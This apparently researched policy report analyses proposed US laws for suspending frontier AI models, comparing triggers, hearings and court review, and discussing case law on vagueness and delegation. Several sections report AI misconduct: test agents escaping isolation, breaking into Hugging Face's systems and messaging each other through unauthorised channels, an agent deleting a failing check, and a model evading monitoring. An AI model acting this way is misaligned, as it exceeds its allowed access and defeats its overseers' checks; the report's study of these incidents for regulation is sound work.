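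The list changed quickly while Congress was working on it. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, with the laws of California and New York. It noted that the draft did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, and that its definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The July bill added both. The single-incident requirement narrowed the suspension power, since a model that helped commit thousands of small, separate frauds would no longer qualify, however large the total. The broader definition made developers report more incidents but did not by itself widen the power to suspend.

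According to Hashim and colleagues, by November Trahan had published a revised version that added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors without people. This could speed up progress and take it out of human control. The drafters had found a gap in the July definitions within four months, and they could fill it easily because the bill had not passed. After enactment, the same correction would need another act of Congress, because the July text lets officials raise the thresholds for which models and companies it covers but not add new kinds of catastrophic risk.

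### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing that there was no time. The order would have to describe the conduct or circumstances behind the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting it.

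A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports its order. If the company applies on the tenth day and the decision takes the full 30, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

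These limits address the worry that a suspension can quietly become a revocation, as it did for Cruise, whose order had no end date. The Secretary would have to explain in writing every 90 days why the danger remained, but in theory could keep doing so for years.

Court review is weaker. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company would never get an ordinary court ruling on it. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June 2026, so under the bill that suspension could have ended without a judge deciding whether the ground for it existed. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

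The publication rules have a similar gap. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, with sensitive details removed. Provisional orders would go to four congressional committees within three days, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them. The public would therefore see the reasons for lifting a provisional order if the Secretary rescinded it, but might see nothing if it lapsed.

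Another provision responds to the use of export controls in June. It would make the emergency power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason by other means would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. This is a real improvement, but an official could still cite a different reason. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, mentioned foreign military intelligence, and the government might say that this was a concern about exports, not catastrophe. The bill covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could look beyond the stated reason, but it would need evidence of the officials' actual reasons.

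Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years. With these penalties, few companies would keep a model running to test the meaning of "imminent". Most would comply and argue afterwards, so the hearing matters more than it might under a law with mild fines.

### A list for the auditors' licences

The same bill uses a very different trigger for licences. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, private auditors with a licence from the Commerce Department. An auditor would lose its licence on any of six findings:

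1. its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate;
2. it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
3. a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
4. models that it verified do not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out;
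5. advances in technology make its methods obsolete;
6. it has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill.

This list of triggers for revocation is in some ways better than Clause B. The word "materially" excludes small errors from the first two items. The fifth requires no fault, so the department could remove an honest auditor whose tests no longer work. But under a literal reading of the last item, an auditor would lose its licence for one late report. These findings "require" revocation, so officials could not choose leniency, as they could under a law that uses "may".

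A list makes sense here because the department would license several auditors with similar duties, which the bill describes in detail. Diver's case for vaguer licensing standards was based on the need for prediction, but these findings mostly concern what an auditor has already done.

For developers, by contrast, the July text has no fault ground for suspension. A developer that knowingly published a false safety report would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, which a company earning billions from a model might choose to pay. The developer could keep its model on the market unless the Secretary also found an imminent catastrophic risk. The deception might be evidence of such a risk, since officials could no longer rely on the company's tests, but it would not be enough alone.

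### The other federal proposals

By December 2026 the revised FRONTIER Act had two serious rivals in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the bills' emergency powers, using the July text for the FRONTIER Act. It also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover "certain emergency situations" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), and a draft that Anthropic had circulated.

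| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days; a hearing on request; courts only after a final order |
| SAFE AI Act | "a serious and immediate danger", as a sponsor describes it | Secretary of Commerce | sponsors promise "due process" |
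| MONITOR Act | no approval for release; also a power to block dangerous models | new regulator in the Commerce Department | a new model stays off the market until approved |
| Anthropic's draft | imminent catastrophic risk | a court, at the government's request | a judge has to agree first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | one of four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | no time limit; 48 hours to seek reconsideration and 60 days to go to an appeals court |

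**The SAFE AI Act** comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. If the final text uses those words, it will have a general ground based on hazard, with tests of how serious and how immediate the danger is. Unlike the wording of the July FRONTIER Act, this phrase ties "immediate" to the danger and does not name any kinds of catastrophe. That would make it easier to apply to a new problem but leave companies less sure what it covers.

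The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, and let the Commerce Department's testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". These powers would give the Secretary much better evidence for an emergency order. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, while the power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Until then, the Secretary could be judging what is dangerous without the government's own standards and evaluators in place. A vague trigger is most likely to produce mistakes of both kinds during this period, though having no emergency power would be worse.

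**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would write into law something like the informal practice that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. A regulator with doubts about a new model could withhold approval without proving an emergency, so the burden of uncertainty would fall on the company. But some dangers become visible only after release, as happened with the drug phenformin and the 737 MAX aircraft. The regulator will then need a ground for suspending a model it has already approved, and officials may be slow to admit the mistake.

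**Anthropic's draft**, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report that month. The trigger has the same wording as the FRONTIER Act's, but the government would have to convince a judge before acting, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it act first and defend its decision later.

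There is a good reason to involve a court. Anthropic lost two models in June 2026 to an official who gave little explanation, and a judge would be harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Courts can also issue temporary orders within a day or so when they have to. But evidence of a new danger is usually thinnest in the first hours, and a judge may wait for more, as the Federal Aviation Administration did in 2019. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it was under existing law. His concern about missed suspensions seems fair, though the existing law here was export controls, which may not have covered the models at all. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making suspension difficult.

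In September, Senate negotiators were working on a further proposal that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a general standard, so if breaching it also allowed suspension, the government would have a broad fault-based ground that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

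### How advocates received the FRONTIER Act

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, welcomed the July bill as better than the earlier draft but did not support it as written. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) presents the bill as a framework of independent checks, mandatory safety plans and enforcement powers. The suspension power depends on the other parts of that framework. The auditors, for example, would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Without them, the Secretary might learn of a danger only from the developer or the news.

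A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) was warmer, calling the bill unusually promising. It also explained why the sponsors had rewritten their earlier draft, which critics had attacked for overriding state law. The July version still overrode new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. It would probably not have stopped a state from creating its own emergency shutdown power, because the clause on "exclusive means" binds only federal officials. A developer could then have faced different federal and California triggers, and meeting the looser one would have been enough to put its model at risk of suspension in California.

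## Which AI incidents would a list of triggers miss?

A list of triggers can miss an incident even when it includes that kind of misconduct. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down, lists a system's escape from its developer's control as a trigger. In July 2026, the month Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. The bill might not have covered this incident, because it limits which companies and systems count and where an incident has to happen. It would more clearly have missed the flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

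### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No court has interpreted the bill, so the readings below are this report's own.

The Secretary can issue an order only after one of four kinds of "covered incident". In the U.S. House text, these are interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

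The bill gives four examples of loss of control: a system disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. None of these counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred".

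Besides the $100 million threshold for computing power, the bill covers only companies that offer the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' revenue. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

A company that receives an order can ask the Secretary to reconsider or go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court. The Secretary must report the order and the determination behind it to Congress, but does not have to publish either. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

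### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computers, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

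According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part.

The posted draft of the bill is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days later, and OpenAI identified its own models' involvement on July 21, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The case is a fair test of the list because the drafters wrote the list before the incident was public.

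Of the triggers, loss of control fits this incident best. OpenAI's account describes no interference with an instruction to shut down. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, so $100 million of damage seems unlikely. Concealment is harder to judge. The agents left each other messages through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning during these tests, so the agents had less monitoring to evade.

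The bill's item on loss of control seems to apply, unless the testing exclusion removes it. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might help the group. OpenAI could argue that it had not lost control in the bill's sense, because the agents were pursuing the goal it had given them, to solve the test, by means it had not intended. But the bill's examples include changing safety restrictions, which concerns means rather than goals.

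There is a reasonable case that the bill's exclusion for testing applies here. The agents were taking a structured test throughout, and the exclusion has no exception for tests that go wrong. Excluding tests is also sensible, because if every bad test result could lead to a shutdown order, companies might test their models less aggressively and learn less about them.

The exclusion may not apply, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. Hugging Face's computers were real, OpenAI did not control them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. The bill does not define "other structured testing", but the word "other" suggests something similar to red-teaming. Some of the misconduct also began during training, which is not the same as testing. From May onwards, agents in OpenAI's training runs had found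 ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

The second reading seems better, at least for what happened on Hugging Face's computers. But a company that could lose an important model would have good reason to argue for the first.

The answer would also affect how early the government learned of the problem. Under the bill, a company has to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. If the May activity was a covered incident and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the activity was not covered, the bill would not have required a report.

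### Does the bill cover an unreleased model?

Broadband Breakfast noticed a second difficulty, which is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The revenue test makes this worse. The bill asks how much the company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, the results are strange:

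| Requirement | OpenAI's internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing power | likely, but not public | likely, but not public | likely, but not public |
| Offered to third parties | no | yes | yes |
| $500 million of revenue from it in 2025 | no | no, released in 2026 | no, released in 2026 |
| A listed incident | probably loss of control | probably loss of control | none |

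On this strict reading, the bill would never cover a model in the calendar year of its release, however much it earned. Companies replace their best models every few months, so the most capable ones would usually be exempt.

A looser reading would avoid this. OpenAI might qualify because of the products it already sells, and the list would then apply to every sufficiently expensive system it runs. The bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives this reading some support, since it suggests that one company can have several covered technologies. A court would probably prefer a reading that covers current models. But the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", and OpenAI's lawyers could cite that phrase against the government.

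This question does not arise under the FRONTIER Act, because its trigger expressly includes internal use. Clause A, the specimen clause based on "a serious abuse of trust", would probably not have covered the incident at all, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after linking its agents to the break-in, and failing to contain a test is not obviously an abuse of anyone's trust.

### The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards

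Lieu's office also said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models in June. The bill's text does not support that claim for Fable 5. Outside researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused harm on the scale the bill lists.

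Fable 5 was doing what its users asked, which few people would call a loss of control. The government could say that a model pursues an unintended goal whenever it answers a request that its safeguards should have blocked. Even then, the exclusion for structured testing might apply if the researchers were testing the model methodically.

The requirement that an incident "has occurred" is a bigger obstacle, because the emergency power to issue orders does not cover a credible risk of one. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the words "credible risk" come from a section about the shutdown tools that companies must maintain. When the Secretary writes rules for those tools, one option to consider is a set of graduated measures for responding to a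 credible risk.

This is a fault in the list only if the flaw was dangerous. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the bill would have prevented a wrongful suspension. If officials were right that it could give users a working cyberweapon, they would have had to wait until someone used the weapon. Even then, they could have suspended the model only if the attack caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or if they had evidence that the model had escaped control.

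### Items that are themselves vague

Some items on the list still require the Secretary's judgment. "Another high-stakes context" presumably includes an intensive care unit, but may or may not include a company's payroll or a university's exam marking. The bill gives only critical infrastructure as a comparison. The concealment item requires someone to decide whether a system had an "intention", and there is no agreed way to do that.

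Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum severity. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails a check, and the agent deletes the check instead. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI acknowledges that it occurs in current frontier models. If every such case counted as loss of control, the Secretary would have grounds to act against most leading systems much of the time, and companies would have to report many trivial incidents.

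An order has to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could not shut down a model over one deleted check. But the trigger would no longer be much help in separating serious cases from ordinary ones. An official who already wanted to act against a company could search its records for signs of an unintended goal, as some American nursing-home inspectors searched for a regulation to cite.

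### Triggers that developers wrote for themselves

AI companies have also written triggers in advance, based on what a model can do. These triggers can apply before anyone is hurt, while most of those on the Kill Switch Act's list cannot. Their history shows how hard it is to set a threshold for technology that does not exist yet.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, named levels of capability, such as being able to help people create biological weapons, and required stronger safeguards at each. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

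Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

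Only the ambiguity is an argument against listing triggers in a law, because a statute could bind all the developers in a country, which would remove much of the worry about competitors. The ambiguity was serious. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

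Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had crossed thresholds that it had written itself. A regulator might not be able to suspend a model when it is similarly unsure, because the company could challenge it to prove that the model had crossed a threshold. An outside agency would also probably find it harder than Anthropic did to tell whether a model had crossed one.

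Some of the early triggers were also too sensitive. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help did not justify the attached safeguards. Reaching the threshold became a reason for further evaluation instead.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a standard. Anthropic calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It still promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

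Outside analysts at the research organisation GovAI were rather negative about the change at first but later became more positive. They preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. They note that the old policy already allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

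OpenAI's thresholds had a clearer effect. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

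On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with stronger safeguards, more monitoring and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

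The trigger therefore led to about four weeks of precautions, and OpenAI acted while it was still unsure. A separate two-week pause in some training followed the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether its model had met it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A regulator might have made the same decisions, but the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree to them.

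A law could copy OpenAI's threshold, but capability alone would be a poor ground for suspension, because a regulator could then suspend Astra however good its safeguards were. The drafters could limit the trigger to models at the Critical level "without adequate safeguards", but "adequate" is a general term that would need interpreting case by case. Words in the threshold itself, such as "hardened" and "novel", are also open to dispute.

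The Kill Switch Act's item on concealment would also be hard to enforce. If a model in ordinary use successfully hid its actions, the trigger would legally apply, but nobody would know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to, though the bill would exclude those cases because they were tests.

### Staying just outside the list

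Once companies know what is on a list, they can arrange their conduct to fall outside it. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They studied, among other cases, British companies that controlled other businesses without meeting the legal definition of owning a subsidiary. This let the companies keep those businesses' debts out of the group's accounts without lying or breaking the rule. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) later examined legal work in the banking crisis.

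The Kill Switch Act would offer several similar opportunities. A company could describe months of internal use as structured testing. It could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and sell only weaker ones. It could also monitor its systems less, since it would have to report only incidents it knows about, and a system that isn't monitored can't conceal anything from a monitor. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was considering any of this in July, when the bill was not yet before Congress.

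The drafters did anticipate that a company might split its sales among subsidiaries to stay below $500 million, so they counted affiliates' revenue too.

The threshold for computing power could miss dangerous models even if no one tries to avoid it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that computing power is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risk. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, dangerous ones may fall below the threshold. The bill measures the cost at current cloud prices, so if computing becomes cheaper, a future model could use far more computing power than today's models and still not be covered.

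A general ground makes this kind of planning harder, though the evidence from companies' lease accounting suggests that the practical effect may be small.

### Why use a list anyway?

A list limits the regulator as well as the company. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official who wanted to suspend Fable 5 would have had to say which incident had occurred. Anthropic could have checked that claim against the list's four items and challenged it in court. The vague items would have left some room for argument, but much less than a general reference to national security.

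A list also lets companies know what to avoid. *Legal Considerations* argues that if a law leaves "frontier model" undefined, some companies will do more than it requires out of caution, while others will break it by accident and be punished. The public would also be harmed by more litigation and weaker enforcement. That argument is about which companies the law covers, but it applies at least as strongly to defining the conduct that can get a company's main product suspended.

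The other defence of a list is that someone can update it. According to its own records, Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026. But easy revision can weaken a trigger. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time and also narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers in question did not require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but a company that can rewrite a trigger just before it applies is not firmly bound by it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

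A regulator's updates would be more credible, because the regulator does not profit from weakening the list. Agencies can usually change a definition faster than Congress can amend a law, and often know more about the technology. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Those updates might fix the revenue test and bring in unreleased models. Roll Call reported that the agency would also set rules for which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to correct the testing exclusion itself.

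That correction would be easy to write, because the exclusion could end as soon as a system gains unauthorised access to computers outside the test, which is a fairly precise event. A better list could therefore cover the Hugging Face incident. The Fable 5 case is harder, because the drafters would have to replace "has occurred" with something like "is likely to occur soon". Someone would then have to judge how likely the harm was, so the list would allow much of the discretion that its drafters wanted to avoid.

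## Would a court uphold a suspension under a vague ground?

An American court would probably uphold a suspension under Clause A, the sample clause that requires "a serious abuse of trust", if the developer had done something plainly dishonest, such as forging a safety test. The regulator would be more likely to lose if it suspended a developer for conduct that nobody had reason to think was forbidden, or if it kept a system offline for months without a hearing. Judges rarely strike down a business regulation because its wording is broad. More often they leave the law in place and cancel a particular order.

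### Vagueness

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment, requires laws to give fair warning of what they forbid and to guide the officials who enforce them. Courts apply these requirements less strictly to businesses than to people accused of crimes, such as the speeding driver in Montana.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village near Chicago required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sold pipes, rolling papers and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes, and displayed some of its stock beside a guide to growing marijuana. Flipside sued instead of applying for a licence. An appeals court worried that the ordinance might cover paper clips next to a copy of *Rolling Stone*. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because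 it plainly covered some of what Flipside sold. The Court held that a business challenging a whole law as vague has to show that the law is vague in all its applications, unless the law threatens rights such as free speech.

The Court gave several reasons for this leniency. Economic rules often deal with a narrow subject. Companies plan carefully and can be expected to read the law before they act, and they may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones, and a law gives better warning if it applies only to people who meant to do what it forbids.

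Most of this helps Clause A. Frontier developers employ many lawyers, and "abuse" suggests deliberate conduct. A developer that forged a test could not escape suspension by arguing that the clause is unclear about another developer's late incident report. But *Johnson v. United States* (2015) has since weakened the "all applications" test, so a few clear cases might no longer be enough to defeat a challenge to the whole clause.

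Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the Court's categories as blunt, and a suspension also fits awkwardly into them. It is a civil measure, but losing a model that earns billions of dollars would hurt a company more than many criminal fines. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a similar objection in 2018, writing that civil penalties can cost people their professional licences and livelihoods. In the Flipside case, the Court thought that the ordinance's stigma might justify a stricter test, because few shops would want to brand themselves as sellers of drug equipment. A public finding that an AI company had seriously abused someone's trust would also carry a stigma. A ground based on danger would carry less, which is a small legal advantage.

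### Fair notice

A developer could accept that Clause A is valid and still argue that it had no warning of how the regulator would apply the clause. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). To dispose of old electrical transformers containing toxic chemicals called PCBs, General Electric rinsed them with a solvent and then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency read its rules as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The court found that reading permissible but cancelled the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified the agency's reading with "ascertainable certainty". Different parts of the agency had disagreed about what the rules meant.

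In 2000, the same court applied the principle to a broadcasting licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had refused to renew a Miami television station's licence because it believed the owner had misused a preference for companies controlled by members of minority groups. The court ruled that the commission had not made clear what it meant by "control".

This defence protects a company's past conduct. General Electric escaped the fine, but after the case it knew what the agency expected. The defence would fail if a developer withheld a test result after an AI regulator had warned it that withholding that result would be an abuse of trust. It would also be weak against an order based purely on danger, because stopping a hazardous system does not punish anyone for past conduct.

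Companies have a stronger case when a regulator changes its policy after they act. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a change in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012). The FCC had advised broadcasters in 2001 that brief or isolated material was less likely to be indecent. In 2003 ABC broadcast an episode of a police drama that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The FCC tightened its policy the next year and later fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million for the episode. The government argued that a 1960 statement about televised nudity had given enough warning, but the Court disagreed and set aside the order imposing the fine.

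Fox, the other broadcaster in the case, had not been fined for two swear words at awards shows, and the FCC promised not to hold the incidents against it. The Court protected Fox anyway, because the FCC still had the legal power to consider the incidents later and because the FCC's findings could damage Fox's reputation. An AI regulator therefore could not defend Clause A merely by promising to use it sparingly. But the decision would help little in challenging the first suspension under a new law, because the regulator would not have changed an earlier policy.

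### Does it matter if a model's output is speech?

Courts demand more precision when a law may restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined possible legal challenges to a law requiring government approval of AI models. They expected courts to find that the First Amendment gives some protection to the development of language models or their outputs, though the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. A licensing system for protected speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Clause A would do badly on the requirement for clear standards.

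Mark and Scher think many safety tests could avoid this problem because the tests measure a model's behavior, such as seeking power, rather than the opinions it expresses. They accept that a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons would probably count as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn, which they consider difficult but possible.

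The objection that the ground is vague would have little force if the developer had forged test results, since the suspension would concern the company's dealings with its regulator. It would be much stronger if officials suspended a chatbot over its political answers, calling them an abuse of trust. A court could reject that suspension without striking down the clause.

### Has Congress given away too much?

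Congress can let an agency work out how to apply a law, but it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, among others. Congress had set no maximum for the charges that pay for the fund and required only that they be "sufficient". Six justices thought this was definite enough, because the FCC could collect no less and no more than the programmes needed.

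The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter. It also accepted that the services covered by the fund could change with technology, because the FCC always had to consider whether a service was essential, affordable and widely used. An AI law could similarly let the regulator update its safety standards under fixed criteria.

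Clause A gives little guidance on its own because it doesn't specify whose trust matters or what the suspension is meant to protect. But courts read a clause together with the rest of its statute. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, lower courts will likely pay more attention to this context and to whether the guidance is proportionate to the power granted. If the law also stated its purpose and listed developers' duties to the regulator, a court would probably uphold the clause.

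Procedure can also help a vague ground survive in court. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries. It treated the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair methods of competition", which sounds just as vague, differently because the commission had to file a complaint, hold a hearing and make findings that a court could review.

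Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the 2025 majority but, SCOTUSblog reported, left open whether independent agencies should be treated differently. That question matters less since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the head of a new AI regulator would probably answer to the president.

A more serious obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that it applies to approving AI models. Clause A clearly authorises a regulator to suspend a system or a licence, but it would not clearly authorise the regulator to halt all frontier development by declaring that the whole industry had abused the public's trust.

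### Who decides what "serious abuse of trust" means?

For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now use their own judgment. In the 1977 phenformin case, the judge approved the Secretary's own criteria for an "imminent hazard". A judge today would be more likely to start by deciding what the phrase means.

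Some statutory terms still give the agency discretion. Goodson (2025) argues that Congress uses words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" for this purpose, and that they are deliberately open-ended rather than ambiguous. "Serious" may be such a word, but "abuse of trust" looks more like a legal concept, and American judges already apply a similar one when they sentence people who abused a position of trust. A court might therefore decide for itself what counts as an abuse of trust and give the regulator some leeway in judging whether it is serious.

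Drafters could make suspensions easier to defend in court by letting the regulator suspend a developer that "in the regulator's judgment" has committed a serious abuse of trust. This wording would also weaken court review, which is one of the main protections against wrongful suspensions. The regulator would still need evidence and a reasoned explanation, since courts set aside arbitrary decisions even when an agency has wide discretion.

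A company may also find it harder to claim that it had no notice when judges interpret the statute themselves. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission sued the company for "unfair" security practices. Wyndham argued that it could not have known what level of security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a company is entitled to "ascertainable certainty" about what the law requires when judges defer to an agency's interpretation, but that when judges interpret the statute themselves, the company need only have been able to foresee that the statute might cover its conduct. If other courts follow that reasoning after *Loper Bright*, a developer suspended under Clause A will find it harder to win for lack of notice, as General Electric did.

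### Suspending first and holding the hearing later

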